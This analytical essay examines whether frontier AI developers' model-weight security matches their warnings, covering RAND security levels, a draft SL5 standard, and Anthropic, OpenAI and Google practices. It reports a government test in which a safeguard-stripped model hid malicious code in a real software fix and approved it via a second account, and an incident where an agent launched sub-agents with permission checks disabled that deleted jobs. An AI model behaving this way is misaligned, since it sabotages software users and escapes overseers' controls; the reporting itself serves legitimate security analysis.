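The need for government help excuses a company's weak security only if that help would make the difference between failure and success. If SL3 is enough to keep out China, a company can do that by itself and has little excuse for not doing so. If nothing is enough, a government can't make the weights safe either, and a developer that takes the danger seriously has to ask whether it should create them at all. RAND thinks government help would make the difference, and that is probably the most common view, but it is a judgement about attacks that mostly stay secret.

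The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Some thought output caps were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate users, while others thought they did not work and would severely harm ordinary research. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity and company culture. A company that declines one of them may be following the advice of experts who oppose it.

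The experts were not divided in this way over the basics. Many independently stressed the importance of well-built, modern security foundations, without which a security team cannot see what is happening on its own network.

### A first draft of SL5

Two years after RAND's report, engineers began to turn its top level, SL5, into specifications. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, about five years after Ladish's talk, so his discouraging figure may turn out to be close.

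The draft covers only what takes longest: buildings, hardware, and skills that an organisation needs years to acquire. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 rules within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to work under those rules now. Preparing this way is much less of a burden than operating at SL5, because researchers can work more or less as before while the company puts up the right building. Such preparation is also what the timing explanation predicts.

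In the design, the network for developing and using the protected models has no connection to the outside. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. Researchers and AI models can try out new code more freely in the rest of the network, away from the weights. Hardware strictly limits how much data can leave each enclave, and staff must carry anything larger on encrypted storage devices. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to stop doing so. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues mention having the sites exchange their results once a day by physical delivery.

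The design can't serve outside customers, because nothing on the network is open to the public. It is mainly meant to protect a company that is close to automating AI research, which may earn more by using its best model for that research than for answering customers' questions. The same design would be very expensive for a company that relies on subscriptions.

Chips show why an early start matters. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can shut out the computer they sit in, encrypt what they send to one another and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because they depend on a separate processor for some of this protection. Chip makers must build such features in before they finalise a design, so an AI company has to ask for them years ahead and cannot add them later by spending more.

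The draft leaves some gaps that the government could fill:

- **Staff vetting.** The authors propose five levels of screening, using a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in. They call the result the strongest feasible private approximation of government vetting, but they do not know whether it is good enough.
- **Encryption equipment.** Government bodies and their contractors can use devices certified by the NSA, which meet a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft.
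- **Chip manufacturing.** The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip suppliers, is closed to private firms unless they work for the government.

Vetting is the only one of the three measures among the paper's main open questions. The paper says that the better encryption devices "may be preferable" and that the foundry programme "could be useful", which suggests that neither is indispensable. Vetting is an obstacle partly because privacy laws in states such as California may limit how closely a firm can watch its staff. A company's collection of clearance forms would also be a target, as the government's own collection was.

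The draft is less reassuring about sabotage. RAND's 2024 report was about theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop an enemy from slipping harmful material into a model's training data. They say that no one can reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has prepared it, and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. Ladish's claim that no new science is necessary holds much better for preventing the theft of weights than for preventing data poisoning.

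The paper's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, though they don't necessarily endorse every requirement. Both companies therefore have senior people who know which preparations take longest. The SL5 Task Force still expects SL5 to arrive too late for the first automated AI research on the present path.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

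A company could keep its weights perfectly safe and still lose much of its lead if a thief learned its research methods. RAND's 2026 report on research ideas notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns the methods, and has enough chips and engineers to use them, can build better models for years, while stolen weights provide only one model.

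RAND held a workshop with 20 experts and set out five levels for protecting ideas, parallel to the levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats, and a more divided network. RAND thinks a company could probably manage this and still look like a company. The fourth and fifth might need government support, and could involve government-standard vetting, shielded buildings, and limits on researchers' travel and whom they talk to.

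The most important defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people understand the whole method. This is a heavier burden than locking up a file because it affects conversations, documents and meetings all day.

RAND puts the limit of what a company can comfortably do alone in about the same place for ideas and weights, just above the third security level. The two reports share two authors and a framework, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, if RAND is right, a company with SL5 protection for its weights could lose its ideas to a rival state, which may lead executives to doubt that the expense is worthwhile. But a terrorist group that cannot train a large model has little use for stolen ideas, so protecting the weights still matters most for preventing misuse by such groups.

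### The cost in money and speed

Estimates of how much SL5 would cost and how much it would slow work are little more than informed guesses. Ladish suggested about a third of an AI company's total budget but said he was not confident in the figure. RAND's experts gave widely different estimates of how the strictest measures would affect productivity. Brundage's example of a ruinous halving of research speed was hypothetical.

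The harm a slowdown does to a company depends on the size of the slowdown and the company's lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its closest rival works at the developer's original pace. If security slows the developer's research by 10%, its lead lasts two and a half years. At 25% the lead is gone in a year, and at 50% it is gone in six months. A company might reasonably accept a 10% slowdown and refuse a 50% one, so Brundage's argument is strong against the full SL5 list but weak against measures that slow research by a few per cent.

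The delays have several causes. Under SL4 rules, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to spot anything malicious. Common AI software would probably fail a strict security review, and securing or replacing it would take a lot of work. Safety research could suffer more than most work because people who study a model's inner workings need close access to the weights.

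Good design can recover some of the lost time. RAND thinks narrow software interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because researchers who never touch the weights do not need the strictest supervision. The freer network around the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft serves the same purpose. Developers who built such tools early would lose less speed when they tightened the rules, and they could build them at SL3 without anyone's permission.

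### Models on classified networks

Commercial AI models already run on classified US government networks, where cleared staff can query them without an internet connection. This disproves the simplest version of the inability explanation, that a leading model can't be useful under strict isolation.

But the government supplies much of the security in these cases, including the clearances, so they are better evidence of what a company can do with a state's help than alone. A classified network also doesn't necessarily meet SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to start with the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information and add further controls. A lack of reported thefts doesn't prove safety either. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

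Training is harder to secure than running a finished model. A finished model uses a fixed program and sends out little text, so its owner can set a low limit on outgoing data. A training cluster takes in huge quantities of outside data and runs code that researchers keep changing. A cluster spread over several sites also has to move far more data between them than the limit would allow. RAND's more recent finding that a highly secure facility is possible today is also limited to data centres that only run finished models.

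The developer also keeps its own copy. RAND warns that thieves can still steal the weights of a well-defended system if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A spy who wants a model that runs on a classified network would therefore do better to steal the developer's copy.

The government has no finished design to hand over for training clusters either. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) records that Congress told the defence secretary in December 2025 to develop a security framework for the Pentagon's own AI. The federal standards agency NIST was still taking comments on draft guidance for AI data centres in September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, argues for going faster, through a national effort to reach that level. Government help with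 training clusters would therefore mean years of joint development, and a company that waits for the government to begin is also delaying engineering it could do alone.

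## Whether developers have taken the steps open to them

AI companies can reach SL3 without help from an intelligence agency, so the steps they have and haven't taken toward it are better evidence of their leaders' beliefs than the companies' weakness against Chinese spies.

### The December 2026 ratings

According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter gave the *Financial Times* the ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper published them on 4 December 2026, and Reuters said it could not verify the story independently. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied both companies' security practices and told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

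Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems has some merit. An outside reviewer can't check, for example, whether a second person reads a request before approving it. This is a good reason to treat the ratings as imprecise, but they could as easily be too high as too low, because an outsider misses hidden flaws as well as hidden defences.

Anthropic could answer the question by giving outside reviewers access, as it has done for a related system. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the software Anthropic uses to monitor AI use inside the company. A security blogger reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the tester found several new weaknesses and that Anthropic has fixed some of them.

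It matters a good deal whether the two companies are at SL3 or just below it. A company at SL3 has done nearly everything that RAND thinks a private firm can comfortably do, so its weakness against China is little evidence of whether its leaders are sincere. A company just below SL3 may also have done most of it, because a company fails RAND's test if even one layer of its defence is weak. The earlier worked example of Bayes' rule treated every miss alike, but a near miss should count for less than a wide one.

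Rosen says better security would require, among other things, isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Yet a company can isolate a network or withdraw an employee's access on its own authority. Rosen also wants classified assessments and specialist expertise from the government, which would help companies choose their defences but would not replace these two measures.

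Anne Neuberger's complaint about the companies' spending is harder to test. Anthropic says it is investing heavily, but without figures for its spending on weight security, outsiders can't tell whether that is close to what Neuberger would consider heavy investment.

### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic's case is the best documented, partly because the company publishes more about its security than its rivals do. It switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Leaders who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to do this, except perhaps to impress customers and regulators.

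ASL-3 had two parts: filters and monitoring to stop customers from getting help with weapons, and security for the model weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers would run only approved software. The company also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It hoped eventually to make copying the weights so slow that it would probably catch a thief who had broken in before they could finish.

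These measures provide real protection, and some are inconvenient. An engineer who must wait for a colleague's approval works more slowly, and a company that limits outgoing data must find out which of its own programs send data where. Anthropic could instead have bought and advertised less disruptive products.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls from the security appendix. Besides the three from 2025, they include physical security keys, a check that each device is authorised, and hourly logins for people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic also divides its network into separate parts, restricts where in the cloud it stores files, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. It attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not reveal which six, so readers cannot tell whether the limit on outgoing data has a caveat.

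Comparing these statements with RAND's list for SL3 shows where the doubts lie.

| RAND's SL3 measure | What Anthropic has said publicly |
|---|---|
| Limits on what can leave the systems holding the weights | In place since May 2025 |
| Approval by two people for sensitive actions | In place for access to the weights |
| Background checks on staff | "Strict" vetting, with no details |
| At least 5% of staff, or two dozen people, in security | Expected ASL-3 to need 5–10% of staff in security and related work |
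| At most 100, 50 and 20 people with successive degrees of access | No published numbers |
| Two independent layers, each able to hold alone | Not clear from the published controls |
| Protection against insiders | Leaves out those with access to systems that process the weights |

Anthropic has taken most of the steps that cost money or are moderately inconvenient. The doubts are about how many people can reach the weights and what would happen if one of them tried to steal them. This is roughly what the incentive explanation predicts, since cutting researchers off from the weights is among the measures that slow research most. But a company may have good security reasons not to publish such details, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean that its defences have a gap. The last row is the only one where Anthropic itself has acknowledged a limit to its standard.

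### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had listed the company's own employees among the attackers the standard should stop. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

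The definition requires no sophistication. It would cover an employee with no hacking skill if her job let her ask for a few hours on the right machine.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the change the day after Anthropic announced ASL-3. Anthropic had called it minor. Greenblatt replied that outsiders could not know this, because the company had not said how many employees could get such access or what counted as a system that processes weights. The exemption might cover a large share of the staff if it included everyone who worked with a model other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also objected to the timing, because a safety policy is of little use if a company lowers a standard just before having to meet it.

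The policy already excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, on the ground that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for a government that already employs weapons scientists, but it does not apply to an employee, who may have no use for a biological weapon but could sell the weights to someone who does, or post them online.

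A better defence is that stopping such insiders is extremely hard, because a company has to trust somebody to maintain the machines that run its models. If the exemption covers only a few dozen engineers whom Anthropic watches closely, it may have little practical effect, and the company may simply have been honest about a risk that its rivals don't mention. Anthropic continued to take measures against insiders after the change. Constantin reports that it has since recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, watching its own staff.

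Even so, the exemption is the strongest single piece of evidence against Anthropic on this question. SL3 should stop disgruntled insiders, among other attackers, and RAND's measures against them at that level don't require state powers. By exempting the insiders with the best opportunity, Anthropic set itself a target below SL3 in this respect. A company that had met that target would be expected to rate "just below" SL3, so Anthropic can't attribute the shortfall entirely to RAND's lack of access.

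Anthropic could instead have kept the old standard and delayed Claude Opus 4 until the company could meet it. How long this would have taken is unknown. Leaders who feared theft but feared falling behind more would have acted much as Anthropic did, and so would leaders who thought this model was not dangerous enough to justify a delay. Strict inability explains the amendment less well, because the amendment exempted the company from a duty that RAND thinks a private firm can meet.

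The policy's scope is also uncertain beyond Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic uses other companies' data centres, and it treats their staff and executives as outside parties subject to separate safeguards, not as insiders. It requires itself to document how a model running in a partner's data centre meets the standard. The protection of the weights therefore depends partly on people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises.

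### A dangerous model and an "out of scope" attacker

Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* for August 2026 that ASL-3 protects against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. State attackers who string together newly discovered software flaws remain out of scope, as do sophisticated insiders. Anthropic concedes that no leading developer can yet stop these attackers.

Anthropic may not think its present models are very dangerous, and its published ratings give this idea some support. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the catastrophic risk from its models as low or very low in all four categories it tracks, which include biological weapons and sabotage by the models themselves. In August it raised two of the ratings, but none went above "low". Given these ratings, leaving top-level security until later looks consistent with sincerely warning that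 future models will be much more dangerous.

But the ratings describe the models with their safeguards working, and a thief would take the weights without the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a test that gives some idea of what an unprotected copy can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, removed the normal safeguards from Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's flagship, and deliberately connected it to the internet. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs a model acted on its own against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine fix to public software, then used a second account to approve its own change.

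Before this test, Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to invited partners who were securing important software. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but more filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

Anthropic presumably lost sales by holding back its best model, Mythos 5, which is good evidence that its leaders took the danger seriously. But the decision is also a problem for the timing explanation, because a model too dangerous to offer to the public without extra filters was dangerous enough to protect against thieves who would remove them. The company can reply that a Chinese intelligence agency is less likely than an anonymous customer to attack hospitals, but it has also warned about AI shifting the balance of power between countries. The blogger's defence is that freely downloadable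 models such as the Chinese GLM 5.3 are just as capable. If he is right, a theft would add little to the danger, but withholding Mythos 5 would also have achieved little.

Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more places to try. It thinks AI is improving faster than defences. Stricter checks on customers and better protection against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they close off easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

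This forecast is candid, and it makes a plan to deal with states later hard to justify. A company that expects the gap to widen has to do more each year just to stay at the same level. Anthropic's own decisions also cause some of the widening. It doesn't have to place its weights with a new provider before that provider's security is ready, although a rival that accepted the risk would get the computing power first.

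### Lapses that no foreign spy caused

Anthropic also disclosed several more basic mistakes in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not apply the filters that block dangerous biology to any traffic from its human-feedback contractors, who rate and test models. That traffic comprised about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

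The lapse began in the same month as ASL-3, and Anthropic missed it in its February 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. This was a failure of filters rather than of weight security, but it shows how a large organisation can write an elaborate standard and still miss something basic, without anyone having decided that the danger is unreal.

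On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. They never reached the weights. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outsider's tip rather than detecting it itself, then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

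A third incident happened on a computing cluster with what Anthropic considers very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not recording that employee's use of AI and discovered the agents only because of the damage. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all AI use on sensitive clusters.

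An unmonitored agent on a sensitive cluster is a failure of the security basics that RAND's experts stressed, and ordinary engineering can fix it. These incidents fit a company growing faster than its procedures better than one that disbelieves in the danger, since a company that didn't care would have had little reason to look for such failures, let alone publish them. Its rivals may have had similar lapses and not disclosed them, so it would be a mistake to rank the companies by how many failures each has disclosed.

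### OpenAI's controls came in stages

OpenAI's early record is worse. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep China out. OpenAI later dismissed him and said his security concerns were not the reason.

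The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But the company's leaders had already begun to warn publicly about catastrophic AI, and they could easily have asked federal investigators whether their guess about the hacker was right. At that stage, OpenAI acted much like an ordinary software company dealing with an embarrassing but limited breach.

By June 2024 OpenAI's defences had improved, at least by its own account. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it described a system that grants staff access to sensitive resources only for a limited time and can require several people's approval. Its research machines could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also said that internal and outside teams tested these defences.

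More disruptive changes followed in 2025. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved much of its proprietary technology onto computers isolated from other networks, installed fingerprint scanners and blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved. Staff on a secret project had to check that a colleague was also cleared for it before discussing it in a shared office. According to the newspaper's sources, the company moved faster after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

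Some of these measures go beyond SL3, and they make work harder. OpenAI adopted them without a government order, which shows that a company can accept inconvenience for security. However, it reportedly did so in response to a competitor's success. This fits the incentive explanation, which predicts that a company will respond faster to commercial loss than to its own warnings about catastrophe. But the DeepSeek episode may also have convinced OpenAI's leaders that China was closer than they had thought.

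OpenAI has since continued in the same direction. Constantin describes turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security, and it has recruited from the CIA. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Appointing people with this background is easier than cutting researchers' access, but they are more likely to demand those cuts.

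OpenAI's security target is less clear. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that links its models' abilities to safeguards, calls for a "High" standard of security for models that could, for example, help novices make known biological weapons. It describes that standard in general terms, such as layered defences, minimal access and independent audits, without tying it to a RAND level. For models with "Critical" abilities, the next step up, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had worked out what security they need. That is a serious promise if the company keeps it, but it also means that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the protection for the models it feared most, even though secure buildings and chips take years to prepare.

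### Google DeepMind's modest targets

Google DeepMind has an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because it belongs to a corporation with decades of experience defending its networks. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, and it responded by rebuilding its internal systems so that no computer was trusted merely for being on the office network. The December 2026 reviews covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they do not show how much difference this experience has made.

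Google DeepMind's stated targets are surprisingly low. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of February 2025, matches dangerous abilities with RAND's levels:

| What the model could do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Give significant help to people with few resources who want to cause mass casualties with biological or similar weapons | SL2 |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 |
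| Fully automate the work of a team of Google's AI researchers | SL4 |

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 security for a model that might help terrorists make a biological weapon, but stopping terrorist groups takes SL3. The company may think that a group able to steal the weights would not need the model's help, or that few terrorists would go to such trouble. Its actual defences may also be well above SL2, since Google has search and cloud businesses to protect. But the limits of what private firms can achieve do not explain why it set the target at SL2.

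As another reason for its caution, the company wrote in the framework that one developer's security benefits society much less if other developers don't adopt similar measures, because a thief can steal from a less careful competitor. This is the incentive explanation, stated by a developer. It is partly true, particularly if several companies have equally capable models, but it doesn't excuse the company with the best model, since no competitor has an equally capable one to steal.

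Google's experience also shows how hard insiders are to stop. Linwei Ding, an engineer there, copied hundreds of confidential files about its AI chips and data centres between 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the US indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance so that he seemed to be at work. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

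Ding took documents rather than model weights, and documents are so much smaller that a limit on outgoing data would hardly have hindered him. Still, he evaded one of the world's best-funded corporate security departments for about a year without advanced hacking. Google had strong commercial reasons to stop him, so the case supports the claim that protecting against insiders is inherently difficult. The badge trick is evidence against that claim, since a guard or a second check would have been enough to catch it.

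### Break-ins that missed the weights

In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. In October, a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours.

Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's systems through software bought from another company. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking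 the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the defences around the weights worked. A company at SL3 expects someone to get into its office systems eventually and puts further barriers between those systems and the weights. The intrusion is therefore compatible with an SL3 rating, and headlines about hackers inside an AI company can make its protection of the weights look worse than it is.

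It does show that an attacker without a state's resources could learn things useful to a state. Salary records and private messages would help a foreign agency work out which employees are in debt, angry with a manager or likely to answer a recruiter. The agency could then approach the people with access to the weights, the insiders Anthropic left out of its standard.

The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had reached the weights. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Both companies therefore have concrete reasons to treat insiders as a current threat.

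### Three replies from the companies' side

A defender of the companies can first say that outsiders cannot see good security or much of the money spent on it. This answers much of Neuberger's complaint, since she may be underestimating what they spend. It is a weaker answer to the ratings, because spending does not by itself prevent theft. If the companies have spent enormous sums and still reached only SL3, then either SL3 is harder to reach than RAND thought or they have spent the money badly. Either explanation would count against the view that they disbelieve in AI danger.

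Growth is another excuse, and probably the best one for the lapses of 2026. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half its employees at the end of that year have worked there for less than twelve months. The company must check their backgrounds, learn which of them need access and withdraw that access when they change jobs, all while its engineers add data centres and forgotten settings build up in its older software. The contractors' missing filters and the agents on the sensitive cluster are typical of a company growing this fast. But companies choose how fast to grow. A firm that can't secure new computers as quickly as it buys them could buy them more slowly, and the main reason it doesn't is competition.

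The third reply, that SL3 is difficult even for a company that wants it, is stronger than the division between private and state measures suggests. A company can find the new research tools and independent layers on RAND's list hard to build even if it doesn't need a government's help. Ding's success at Google shows how much damage one trusted person can do, even at a company with far more experience than OpenAI or Anthropic.

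The two companies' similar ratings offer some support for this view. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they wanted a company that took AI safety more seriously. If security depended mainly on private belief, one might expect Anthropic to be clearly ahead by now. Their similar levels suggest that something the companies share, such as the difficulty of the work or competitive pressure, matters more than the differences between their leaders. The evidence is thin, because RAND's levels are broad and two companies are a very small sample. Their leaders may also be equally worried or equally complacent.

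The difficulty of securing AI models is a better excuse for being late than for lowering the standard. RAND published its list in May 2024, so by December 2026 the companies had had two and a half years to work on it. They put in place many of the measures that don't require government help, including several that annoy their own researchers. A company that thought the danger was purely a sales pitch would not have done that much. But Anthropic also exempted the insiders with the best access, and Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that might help build biological weapons. Both companies chose these targets and could have set higher ones without a government's permission.

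## What developers asked of the US government in 2025, and what followed

A company that needs the government's help to protect its models has good reason to ask for it. The leading developers had a chance to ask in early 2025, when the White House requested ideas from the public for its AI Action Plan, a programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. The developers knew that their responses would be public and that the new administration disliked regulation, so the responses show only what each company was willing to ask for openly.

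### Anthropic's eight requests

Anthropic responded on 6 March. It expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to treat such AI as a "critical national asset". Anthropic (2025) argued that the theft of even one leading model could badly undermine US export controls, because the thief would get a model made with computing power that the US had refused to sell. It made eight requests about security at AI companies.

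| Request | Cost to Anthropic if granted |
|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels for sharing intelligence about threats | Staff time |
| Regular work with US and allied intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' abilities | Staff time |
| Making adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority | None |
| Faster security clearances for people in the industry | None |
| New federal standards for the cyber and physical security of AI computing clusters | None while the standards are voluntary |
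| Federal standards for confidential computing | None while the standards are voluntary |
| Security requirements for AI systems that the government buys | Compliance, or the loss of federal customers |
| A study of the security that highly autonomous models may need | None at first, but it could lead to rules |

Only the purchasing requirement would oblige Anthropic to do anything, and only if it wanted to sell to the government. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic went further and said the law should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It also wanted export restrictions on some model weights. The government would learn from the tests how dangerous a model was, but the testing rule would not make the company guard the model better.

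Anthropic asked the government to "partner with industry leaders" on security, but did not say that it was unable to protect its models alone. It offered little in return beyond building on the voluntary testing it already did with the US and British governments.

Anthropic's security requests took up about a page. Its summary lists security as one of six subjects, along with testing, chip exports, energy, government use of AI and the economy. Anthropic also mentioned theft when arguing for more electricity, warning that developers short of power might move their model weights to countries where the weights would be easier to steal. The risk is real, but the warning also helped Anthropic argue for the 50 gigawatts of new power it wanted for the industry by 2027.

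### OpenAI's single line on espionage

A week later, OpenAI (2025) sent 15 pages on state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. As part of one item in a list of six, it asked the government to give companies "tools and classified threat intelligence" to deal with national security risks, including economic espionage by China. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not say it was unable to protect its models without help.

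OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government access to their models and share what they learned. In return, the government would protect them from liability and from state laws on AI. By OpenAI's count, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

The state measures OpenAI objected to included SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable precautions against theft, including theft by sophisticated hackers. In the same list of requests, OpenAI was therefore asking for help against spies and for protection from the kind of law that would have required it to guard against them. It probably objected more to the bill's other duties, and one national rule may well be better than fifty state ones. But it did not propose a national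 duty to secure model weights in place of the state one.

OpenAI also asked for faster facility clearances, which a company needs before it can do classified work and which can take a year or longer. It wanted them to build custom models for national security agencies. A cleared company must follow government security rules, so the request might have improved OpenAI's defences, but OpenAI presented it as a way to win contracts.

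OpenAI came closest to proposing a binding security rule in its chapter on exports. It suggested that data centres in allied countries might have to keep up-to-date controls for cybersecurity, staff and model weights, ideally the same in each country. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI wherever it built abroad. In exchange, it wanted more countries to qualify for easy access to American chips, with no cap on purchases.

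OpenAI wrote much more urgently about copyright than about the theft of its models. It warned that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It made no comparable claim about China stealing its models, though such theft would presumably help Chinese AI more than access to copyrighted books would.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and their industry body

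Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long and has two sentences on improving AI security. Google proposed joint research on data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing, and more sharing of information about threats. It also suggested that federal agencies could write guidelines for security protocols. Most of the document concerns energy, export rules, state laws, access to training data and federal purchasing. Google used security partly as an argument against regulation, opposing some disclosure requirements by arguing that they would give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting round protections. Its public summary of the response leaves out model theft.

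Google may need less help, since it has defended its own networks against state hackers for many years, but that explanation does not apply to OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sent a three-page submission asking for better ways of measuring AI risks, international standards, and government testing of models for dangerous abilities (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It has a programme on securing advanced models, but it made no specific request about the theft of model weights. A body that represents competitors tends to ask for what all of them can accept, and one of the six was releasing its weights publicly.

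That member was Meta. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes Meta's submission as mostly a defence of the right to publish model weights for anyone to download. A company that publishes its weights has no reason to ask for help guarding them, so we can't tell from Meta's silence on the subject whether the company could prevent theft. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists requests from Microsoft about electricity, data, skills and the use of AI in cybersecurity. Of the companies the article covers, CrowdStrike, which sells security software, called most clearly for protecting AI models themselves.

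Platformer also found that OpenAI and Google each used the word "safety" once, Meta never used it, and Anthropic used it only in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The companies were tailoring their submissions to the administration, so their silence about catastrophe is poor evidence of what they believed. This explains less well why OpenAI and Google gave only a few lines to Chinese theft of American technology, an AI danger that the administration did want to hear about.

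### Costless and binding requests

Most of these requests would have required nothing of the companies. A company would want free intelligence about Chinese hackers if it feared theft, but also if it merely disliked losing trade secrets or wanted better relations with Washington. A company that saw no danger, however, would have little reason to request something that would oblige it to spend money, accept inspection or slow down.

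Invented figures can illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose a worried company has a 95% chance of asking for free intelligence and an unworried one has an 80% chance. A reader who starts at even odds that a company is worried should move only to 54% after seeing the request. Now suppose a worried company has a 40% chance of asking for a costly rule and an unworried one has a 10% chance. Starting again from even odds, the reader should move to 80% if the company asks for the rule, but only down to 40% if it doesn't, because many worried companies wouldn't ask either.

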